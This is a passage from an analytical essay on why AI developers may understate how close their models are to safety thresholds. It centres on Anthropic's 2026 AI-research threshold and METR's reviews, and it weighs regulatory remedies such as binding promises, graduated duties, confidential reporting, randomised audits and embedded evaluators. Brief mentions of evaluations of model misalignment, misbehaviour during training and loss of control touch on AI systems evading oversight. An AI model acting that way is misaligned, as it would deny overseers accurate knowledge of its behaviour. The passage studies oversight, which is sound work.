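The April clarification could change whether a model crossed the threshold, because it set the threshold at doubled progress rather than doubled productivity. Anthropic said that readers had found the text ambiguous and that the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Even so, it would have been hard to deny that productivity had doubled, while it was still open to argument whether progress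 had. Anthropic had a good reason to choose progress as the measure, since researchers can work much faster without producing better models at the same rate. They may still have to wait for computing power, for example.

The August report is the best-documented case of a developer describing itself as further from a threshold in public than in private. Anthropic gave METR both a public and a private version. The central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. It thought the public wording understated the speed-up and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

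The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" may well have been true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. No one could measure the factor precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. When METR later estimated the change in pace from benchmark scores, its main figure was 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. But the public version left out how close Anthropic thought it might be to the threshold, which is a mild case of under-reporting in the broad sense used here.

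In November Anthropic declared the threshold met. If Karnofsky's argument is right, a company will admit more once the consequences of admitting it are lighter, and they had certainly become lighter. Under the new policy, the declaration committed Anthropic to research on better security, detailed records of its AI development, closer checks on its models' behaviour and reports subject to outside review, but it did not require a pause. Anthropic could also have waited longer, because none of its current models had clearly met the threshold, but it relied on the words "or expect" to make the declaration.

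The models had also improved since February, METR had published its assessment five days before, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies that do so can be sued for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, and investors may be pleased to learn that AI is speeding up the company's research. Zinner found the declaration in the filing for investors but no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. At that time, the latest dated entry on the policy page was the August report, so Anthropic appears not to have revised the policy again before making the declaration.

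At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Nine months earlier, the company had dropped an implied promise of a broader pause. A pause in general release reduces the company's sales, but it need not stop staff from building new models or using them for research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, still rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

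### Rival explanations

The ratchet effect explains little of this history, because the burdens that worried Karnofsky were in Anthropic's policy before any test took place. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would respond to its results, and it planned to use the evidence from each threshold to urge other companies and officials to act. By November, Amodei was asking for laws that would include speed limits on AI development. A company that wants stricter rules for everyone has no reason to hide the evidence for them. A chief executive's public statements are weak evidence of what a company wants, but the internal account also supports this view, since Karnofsky feared the company's own rules and was disappointed that governments had done so little.

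He did notice something like the ratchet on promises, since policymakers find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. But he welcomes this and hopes companies will adopt more safeguards that don't slow them down, so that laws can later require those safeguards.

Threshold avoidance fits Karnofsky's testimony much better. The line was fixed, crossing it would have been very expensive, and he felt pressure to find that models had not crossed it. The wording of the August report is harder to explain this way, because by then crossing the line no longer implied a pause. Anthropic may have had other reasons to sound cautious, such as not wanting to alarm officials or encourage rivals.

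Uncertain tests could explain many of the same facts, so a developer's cautious verdict does not prove bad faith. Even METR's researchers, who had unusual access to Anthropic's data and no product to launch, disagreed about how fast the company's research was accelerating. Most of them thought that by October it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading, as writing that Anthropic's threshold appeared to have "already been crossed".

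A developer can be unsure about a result and also want to avoid stricter rules, though. It would have to lie to deny a clear result, but if the result is ambiguous, it can choose the reading it prefers and believe it. An incentive to under-report would therefore have the most influence, and leave the least evidence, in the "grey zone" that Karnofsky described.

A more cynical reading is that Anthropic dropped a promise just as it was about to become burdensome. The timing gives this some support, since Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 two weeks after admitting that it was increasingly hard to rule out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August also lists changes made since the previous report to two thresholds, one for AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Karnofsky replied that he had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed.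 He also argued that waiting until the last possible moment would have been worse, because it would have taught other companies that they could scrap such promises whenever keeping them became inconvenient.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents in detail, is less forgiving. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model has technically crossed it but seems harmless, and he wants them to follow it as written. He also complains that in several places Anthropic concedes versions of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. A threshold that moves whenever a model reaches it restrains nobody. But Anthropic set its first thresholds in 2023, when it knew little about how models would develop, and following a badly chosen threshold can waste effort that would have reduced risk elsewhere. Karnofsky gives the example of security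 staff who concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights and may have neglected more ordinary weaknesses.

If the cynical reading is right, the ratchet effect is weaker here. Anthropic's terms got easier as its models improved, and a developer that expects to be able to relax its own rules has less reason to hide a result from itself or its board. Relaxing the rules does harm outsiders who relied on the original promise.

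### Evidence that would separate them

A useful test would be to look for results that cluster just below thresholds. Suppose companies published 25 estimates of how much AI had sped up their research, all between 1.9 and 2.1, and 20 fell below the threshold of two. If estimates in that range were equally likely to fall on either side, 20 or more would fall below two by chance only about once in 500 times. So far there is only one such figure, 1.97, which METR calculated and Anthropic did not publish. Most other thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, so nobody can see how close a result came.

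Clustering would not show why companies were staying below the line. The explanations make different predictions about other evidence:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a ratchet | Understatement even far from a threshold, and more candour after a binding promise not to use the results | No change after such a promise |
| Threshold avoidance | Understatement mainly near thresholds, and more candour once crossing them costs less | The same understatement where crossing costs nothing |
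| Uncertain tests | Similar disagreement among outsiders with the same data, and errors unrelated to the cost of crossing | Errors that grow with the cost of crossing |
| Shedding a costly promise | Looser rules as models approach a threshold, even when the tests are clear | A company keeping an expensive rule after a clear crossing |

Outside testers could supply much of this evidence. If they got higher scores than the developer in at least nine of ten comparisons, that alone wouldn't show under-reporting, because weak elicitation always makes a model look less capable. Such a result would occur only about 1% of the time if the developer's honest errors were equally likely in both directions. A better measure would be whether the gap between outsiders' scores and the developer's widens near a threshold. If outsiders typically scored a model 10% higher on tests with no consequences and 40%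 higher on tests that could trigger a pause, weak methods alone would be a poor explanation, provided the tests were equally hard to run well.

Changes in policy also provide evidence, and Anthropic's is the best example so far. Its declaration in November came after it had made declaring less burdensome, as threshold avoidance predicts, but too much else had changed in the meantime to attribute the declaration to the new policy. Better evidence would come from several companies judging similar models in the same month under policies with different consequences. Researchers could also ask a company's testers to write down their verdicts before they knew the consequences of a high result, then compare these with the verdicts the company published.

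Comparing private and public documents requires fewer assumptions. If a developer is merely uncertain, it should express the same uncertainty in both. Anthropic did not do so in its August report, but one such difference could be an accident of drafting. A series of differences that all made the models look further from the threshold would be hard to attribute to the tests. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, and even METR could share only part of what it learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative because it said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

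## Rules that make it cheaper to disclose

In 2026 Anthropic reduced what it stood to lose by admitting that its models had crossed a threshold, and by November it had made the admission. A government could deliberately reduce that loss for developers. In the worked example, a developer that reported a dangerous capability lost K immediately, through safeguards and delay, and R later, when the rule-maker used the report to tighten its rules. Reducing either loss makes concealment less attractive, but every way of doing so has drawbacks.

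### Promising not to tighten the terms

In the models of Tirole and his co-authors, a regulator that can bind itself does best by promising not to use what it learns. An AI regulator could publish the safeguards it requires at each level of capability and leave them unchanged for, say, three years. It would also promise not to impose extra safeguards on a developer because of that developer's report.

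Britain has regulated privatised utilities in roughly this way since 1984. A regulator caps a company's prices for about five years, and the company keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs until the next review. In August 1994 the electricity regulator, Stephen Littlechild, set new caps for the regional distribution companies, to start the following April. That winter one of them, Northern Electric, resisted a takeover by promising its shareholders more than £500 million, which revealed how much it had to spare. In March 1995, before the new caps took effect, Littlechild announced that he might reopen them, and in July he tightened them for all the companies.

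Littlechild was legally free to do this, and the public was angry about the companies' profits. An AI regulator would face stronger pressure if a developer reported that its model could help someone make a virus. Congress also cannot stop a later Congress from changing a law, and one agency's promise does not bind other agencies that may see the same report.

A government can commit itself more firmly with a contract. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded investors and healthier savings banks to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count goodwill, an accounting asset, towards their required capital, in some cases for decades. Congress largely ended this in 1989 because many savings banks had too little real capital. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts, so Congress could still change the rule, but taxpayers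 had to pay for the change.

If the safeguards turned out to be too weak for a capability that a developer had reported, the AI regulator would have to break its promise not to change them or leave the public exposed. It could make an exception for serious danger, but that exception would cover most of the reports that matter, so the promise would do little to reassure developers.

A published schedule avoids part of this problem. The government promises that a high result will bring only the consequences listed, with heavier safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. This turns some of R into K, which a developer can plan for. But the schedule can't list safeguards for dangers nobody has thought of.

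For such surprises, the government could tighten the rules and compensate the developer. The US Department of Agriculture does something similar in avian flu outbreaks. It pays farmers for birds it orders them to destroy, but not for birds the disease has already killed, so a farmer who delays reporting loses money. In the worked example, concealment saved 75 and cost 40, so a payment of just over 35 would persuade the developer to report. The payment should cover safeguards and delay, but not reward the dangerous result. Even then, a developer that expected the public to pay for containing a capability might try less hard to avoid creating it.

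A promise with an end date also becomes less effective as the date approaches. A British utility had less reason to cut costs just before a price review, because the regulator would soon pass the savings on to customers. A developer that discovered a new capability in the last months of a three-year freeze would have a similar reason to wait to disclose it until the regulator had set the next terms.

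### Smaller steps

Threshold avoidance is strongest where a small difference in results makes a large difference in cost. In France, many employment duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, and economists have found a cluster of firms just below that size. A regulator could give developers less reason to stay below a threshold by replacing one large increase in requirements with several small ones. At the lowest level, a developer might only have to test more often and inform the regulator. At the next level it would add filters, and at the highest it would protect the model's weights from foreign governments.

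Anthropic's 2024 "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities was a step of this kind. The lower of its two thresholds for AI research was another, until the company removed it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in a note to the remaining threshold that it "may be sensible to add" earlier ones with less demanding safeguards.

More steps require more judgements, and the tests may not be precise enough to support them. METR's estimates of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so steps at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 would have led to three disputes instead of one. Frequent testing also takes effort away from improving the tests, which is why Anthropic lengthened its testing cycle from three months to six in 2024.

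Spreading the existing safeguards over several levels can also leave the public less protected, because a model that would have needed all of them at the old threshold may now need only some. A regulator could instead start the light duties earlier and leave the old threshold where it was. That protects people better, but developers keep most of their reason to stay below the threshold.

### Reports with no automatic consequence

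A developer could also publish its assessment of a model without having to act on a bad result. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it introduced in February 2026, come close to this. The table gives the main rules in the July version of its policy.

| | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Contents | Evidence of what each covered model can do, the safeguards in place, the risk that remains, whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and why the benefits justify the risk |
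| Timing | A report every three to six months, covering the position up to 30 days before publication, with separate analyses if a much more capable or riskier model appears in between |
| Redactions | Permitted for reasons such as law, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but Anthropic must disclose that each one exists and aims to give a brief reason |
| Staff access | At least 200 employees receive the full text |
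| Outside review | Compulsory if a report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions |

The last rule does attach a consequence to crossing a threshold, though a mild one. Anthropic's own leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, decide whether a report is redacted heavily enough for the rule to apply. The Trust may also request a review in other cases, but it had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic did invite METR to review parts of that report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing.

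An embarrassing admission in Anthropic's August report is the best evidence for Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest in these reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging that would have exposed the problem.

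According to The Next Web, Anthropic used one of its models to search the conversations, and staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that were not explained by its own teams' activity or by deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

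Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, wrote that he had been wrong and that Anthropic had disclosed a lot it didn't have to. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected the company to disclose them all. His praise assumes that Anthropic left out nothing worse. The admission also concerned a failed safeguard rather than a newly dangerous model, so it supports Karnofsky's claim only indirectly.

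Other parts of the report fit his claim less well. METR thought the wording on AI research understated the speed-up. Anthropic had also narrowed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May, from models that could "significantly help" people make such weapons to models that could stand in for scarce human experts. It then reported that its models might give relevant people significant help but did not meet the threshold. Under the company's own plan, meeting it would have meant extending existing safeguards to more uses and sharing likely routes to a weapon with policymakers, which is far less than a pause. The new wording may describe the danger better, but the company changed the threshold even though the consequences of meeting it had been reduced.

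Low stakes don't guarantee careful work. METR found that the February report had counted one missing survey answer as negative. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

The strongest argument against this design is that the report doesn't oblige anyone to act. GovAI's reviewers thought that breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps intervention, but that reporting an unacceptable risk and still justifying a release would not. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. One was to explore ambitious new ways of securing its models, with a first phase due on 15 May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. Anthropic's *Frontier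 Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company met another goal by completing an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters.

A report can still influence a company. Karnofsky wrote that when Anthropic staff proposed weakening a safeguard described in a published report, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Under its current policy, Anthropic must either keep to the practices described in a Risk Report or disclose noteworthy changes. Eadicicco reported at the end of November that the company had paused releases of advanced models, though no published rule required it to. But a company with less cautious leaders could publish the same findings and release the model anyway.

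This design is limited because somebody else would then have to act on the reports. If governments ignore them, the public learns about a danger but isn't protected from it. If governments respond with stricter rules, developers again have a reason to be less candid.

### The same duties for everyone

A developer loses more from a stricter rule if its rivals escape it, because customers can switch to them. An AI regulator could therefore respond to one developer's report by requiring the same safeguards of every developer with a comparable model. The US Treasury did something similar in October 2008, when it wanted weak banks to accept new capital. A bank that took the money alone would have looked close to failure, so the Treasury put $125 billion into nine large banks together, including some that had not wanted it.

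Applying the new terms to every developer lowers R but seldom reduces it to zero. Suppose that, of the 50 the developer stands to lose later, 40 is business that would go to less restricted rivals and 10 is the cost of running extra safeguards. If the rivals face the same terms, R falls to 10. As with the carmakers, a developer also gains less from hiding something that a rival is about to reveal.

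Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers may not want to report until they know that their competitors will too. They suggest that companies commit together and that each pay a deposit, which it gets back in instalments as long as it takes part in good faith. Only companies that contribute safety information would receive any from the others. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic would prefer independent bodies to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. It would also like countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, so that developers can't gain by moving to a country with laxer standards.

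Uniform duties can impose costs on companies whose models are harmless, as the Treasury's approach did on banks that needed no help. They may not reach rivals abroad, and a rule that takes years to pass does nothing about models on sale now. A shared burden also gives companies a shared interest in avoiding it, which allegedly led American carmakers to delay pollution controls together. A regulator that sets one standard for everyone therefore has more reason to collect each company's results separately and to watch for agreements between companies on how hard to test.

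### Confidential reports

Aviation has the best-known system for confidential safety reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

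NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who broke the rule by mistake and filed a report within ten days can still usually avoid a fine or suspension. This applies only if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year recently. Some people surely file mainly for the protection, but the FAA and the airlines still learn about hazards they would otherwise have missed.

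The FAA can still change the rules for everyone in response to what it learns. A pilot whose report leads to a new rule hardly notices the burden, because hundreds of thousands of others share it. A leading AI developer would bear a large part of any new rule that its report prompted. Its identity would also be hard to hide. Kolt and colleagues propose removing companies' names from reports that go to other developers and outside experts, but concede that readers may be able to guess the source from the tests. They would let suitable government bodies see the names, so this kind of anonymity protects a company's reputation but doesn't prevent the government from imposing stricter rules on it.

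A proposal published in June 2024 applies a similar idea to "dual-use" capabilities, which people can use for both attack and defence. It follows the cybersecurity practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. A coordinating office in the US government would receive reports from developers, outside testers and whistleblowers, and pass the important ones to agencies that could respond. The proposal estimates that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of which would at first come from five to ten companies. It recommends legal protections so that companies can share test results without risking regulatory liability, leaked trade secrets or a damaged reputation.

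One of its hypothetical examples shows both the value and the weakness of the idea. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can break into critical infrastructure, and it tells the coordinator. The government and the developer use the model to find and repair weaknesses, so when an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks do little harm. But in the meantime, policymakers have imposed new security requirements on American developers. Those requirements may well have been the right response to the danger, but they are also the kind of later burden that R stands for.

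The proposal considers several places to put the office, including the federal AI testing centre, partly because companies might worry less about reporting to a body that doesn't regulate them. That argument is weaker now that some of the centre's staff report informally to the White House. California's confidential summaries have a similar limit, since the state can read them even though rivals and the press can't. A regulator that wanted the benefit of NASA's position would need to separate the people who receive reports from those who set the rules, and forbid the recipients from passing on names. The public would have to trust this process without being able to inspect it.

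### Leniency for developers that come forward

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how far a government can reduce penalties for people who confess without encouraging them to break the law. Suppose the fine for an offence is 100 and the authorities catch one offender in five. An offender who stays silent expects to pay 20. If the fine for those who confess is also 20, or slightly less, offenders have no reason to stay silent. Breaking the law still costs about 20, so it is no more attractive than before, and the authorities no longer have to spend money finding the people who confess. The first company to expose a cartel also provides evidence against the others, so competition authorities often treat it more generously, which is why Daimler paid nothing.

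The parallel with AI developers is limited because having a model with a dangerous capability is not in itself an offence, so a developer that promptly reports one faces no fine that the government could reduce. A developer tempted to under-report wants to avoid the safeguards and the tighter terms, and a regulator can't relax safeguards to reward disclosure without leaving people less protected.

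Leniency is more useful for a developer that has already broken a rule, for example by hiding a result or failing to maintain a safeguard it had promised. Like the Canadian tree planters, such a company might be reluctant to reveal an earlier understatement. Suppose the developer in the worked example has hidden its result, and the government has since promised not to tighten the terms. If the developer stays silent, it faces an expected penalty of 20. If it confesses, it loses 30 to safeguards and delay and gains 20 from being seen as capable, so it is 10 worse off before any fine. It will confess only if the fine is below 10, half the amount under Kaplow and Shavell's rule. But with a fine that low, another developer might hide a result until after a profitable launch and then come forward.

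### Which designs change the decision

The next table reruns the worked example, in which K = 30, R = 50, δ = 0.9, B = 20, q = 0.2 and F = 100. The developer conceals if it saves more by concealing (K + δR) than it loses (B + qF).

| Design | What changes | Concealment saves | Concealment costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 75 | 40 | Conceals |
| A promise the developer fully believes | R = 0 | 30 | 40 | Reports |
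| A promise it thinks has an even chance of lasting | Expected R = 25 | 52.5 | 40 | Conceals |
| Three equal steps | A third of K, R and B at each step, but the full penalty | 25 | 26.7 | Reports |
| No automatic consequence | K = 0 | 45 | 40 | Conceals |
| The same duties for everyone | R = 10 | 39 | 40 | Reports |
| A confidential report | Half the R, but no gain in reputation | 52.5 | 20 | Conceals |

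The government's promise is the most effective of these designs, but it works only if the developer thinks there is at least a 78% chance that the government will keep it. Smaller steps work only because the penalty for concealment stays at 100. If the penalty shrank along with the step, every figure would fall by two-thirds and the developer would still conceal. Confidentiality works poorly because the developer loses the benefit of looking capable. That loss matters less in biology, where the capability would impress few customers.

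Removing every immediate consequence fails because R, the later cost, is too large on its own. Once R exceeds about 44, no reduction in K can persuade this developer to report. But a different developer might fear only the immediate cost. For example, a company might worry about its own promise to pause and not about the government. If its K is 50 and its R is 0, concealment saves 50 and costs 40. The government's promise would not change that company's decision, but removing the immediate consequences of reporting would.

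A government seldom knows which of these developers it is dealing with. With these figures, it could persuade both to disclose by halving K and R, since concealment would then save the first developer 37.5 and the second 25 but cost each of them 40. Halving K could weaken safeguards, unless the government did it by reducing the delay or paying part of the developer's costs.

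## Outside testing, audits and penalties for concealment

Even when disclosure carries little burden, the developer still tests its own model and decides what to report. A government could make concealment riskier by raising the chance of detection (q in the worked example) or the penalty (F), or it could have someone else do the testing. Outside testing helps only if the tester is willing to report bad news. The best evidence on what makes testers willing comes from factories in India.

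### Who picks and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The High Court, which created the system, added safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that these rules did not produce honest reports. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

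Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, four things changed:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
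- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these repeat checks.

Under the existing system, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the repeat check found it was above the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very low reading would look more suspicious. Researchers could look for the same clustering in AI test results if developers published enough numbers.

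The new rules cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully for those under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, not the choice of auditors. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. Because all four changes took effect together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although Duflo and colleagues found some separate evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped.

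When they published, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the US Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, but the companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

The White House accord of September 2026 follows the same model, requiring each of the six companies to hire its own auditor by 31 December. An auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to go easy on its client, as auditors in Gujarat did. A well-known firm also has a reputation to protect, but that did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's misleading accounts.

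### Repeat checks for AI tests

A government could copy the Gujarat design by having developers pay into a fund and letting a public body assign the testers. The repeat checks would be harder to copy. Two competent technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but an AI model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. If a second tester gets a much higher score from the same model, the first probably missed something, whereas a lower score may only mean that the second tester made less effort. Paying testers to agree would therefore reward two careless testers who both found nothing. It would be better to pay a bonus for the highest score that others can reproduce. The regulator could also give testers a model in which it had hidden an ability, and see who finds it.

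Random assignment also requires a large pool of testers. Few organisations can test the most capable models, and fewer still have biologists who can judge advice on pathogens, so a developer would keep being assigned the same testers.

How much an outside tester raises q depends on how likely it is to find a hidden capability. In the worked example, the developer had a 20% chance of being caught and would report only if that chance reached 55%. Suppose an outside tester independently has a 50% chance of finding the hidden capability. The combined chance is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, and the developer reports. If the tester has only a 30% chance, the combined chance is 44% and the developer still conceals the capability.

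Outside testers can under-elicit capabilities for the same innocent reasons as developers. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's complaint in 2025 that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was rushed. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. A low score from a rushed tester can even help a developer that wants to conceal a capability, because the developer can cite the score as an independent result.

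### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses too much, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research tests AI models for a living and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But evaluators who work inside a company can also learn which tests it skipped or stopped early, which readers of a system card can rarely find out.

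Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators in during the autumn of 2026. The terms differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | What each assessment needs, which can include unreleased models, source code and training data |
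| Scope | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and their training | Agreed projects, at first on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Redaction | Only in preset categories of sensitive information, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |

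Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and tell the public what they conclude. It says they should have no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it is harder to see how Accenture is financially and operationally independent.

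METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what access can add. It ran from August to late October, mostly before Anthropic announced the new terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included some fifteen staff interviews. This access let METR compare Anthropic's private account of the speed-up with the more reassuring public one. By contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version. They could check its reasoning, but they would have missed any danger that Anthropic had left out of that document.

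Even the larger study depended on Anthropic's cooperation. According to Brinsa, the company could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. METR worked from the company's records and interviews. A developer that had elicited its models' capabilities poorly could still provide complete and accurate records of those inadequate tests.

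Readers had to trust METR because Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. METR was allowed to say where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's worry about helping rivals is a plausible reason for hiding research methods, but it would be a weaker one for hiding whether a model had passed a test.

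OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four organisations but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. METR's first project covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which looks to Mowshowitz like contract work. OpenAI believes the agreements fulfil its promises under the White House accord, and he finds that plausible.

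None of these first projects at OpenAI aims to measure whether a model can help with a biological weapon, the area where a developer has the most to gain from a low score. Outside groups have done related work for OpenAI before, including testing how well GPT-5 could plan laboratory experiments. But they tested early, pre-release versions of a model and did not get the wider view of the company that an embedded evaluator gets.

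### Can embedded evaluators stay independent?

METR accepts no payment for this work, so developers can't buy a good report, as factories in Gujarat did. But it relies on them for access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of its past evaluations as partnerships with the developer. The exceptions are models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (the Qwen family), which METR evaluated with no company involvement. It needed no permission because anyone can download those models. It can't do this with a model that Anthropic or OpenAI keeps on its own computers.

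*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

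Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published the terms, and METR's conduct since then counts against the strongest version of his criticism. METR said that Anthropic's public wording had understated the speed-up, and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold the company said they had not. In May, METR had also criticised the staff survey behind an earlier report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. An evaluator that had become too close to the company might have kept quiet about this. But readers can't see any criticisms METR decided not to make, and its dependence on access would matter most if it found something that could stop a launch.

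Anthropic compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but the comparison omits the examiners' legal position. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges national banks fees and chooses the examiners itself, much like the central fund in Gujarat. A bank cannot dismiss the examiners, but they can still miss problems. The office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had withheld information from the examiners and misled them about the losses.

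Governments could give AI evaluators some of the same protection. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The most useful change might be a rule that a developer can't end an evaluator's access without a regulator's consent.

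### What staff can tell outsiders

Evaluators get much of their information from employees, who can also report a hidden result themselves. Suppose twenty people at a developer know about a hidden result, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which is enough to deter concealment in the worked example. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance that anyone tells falls to 18%, and the developer conceals the result.

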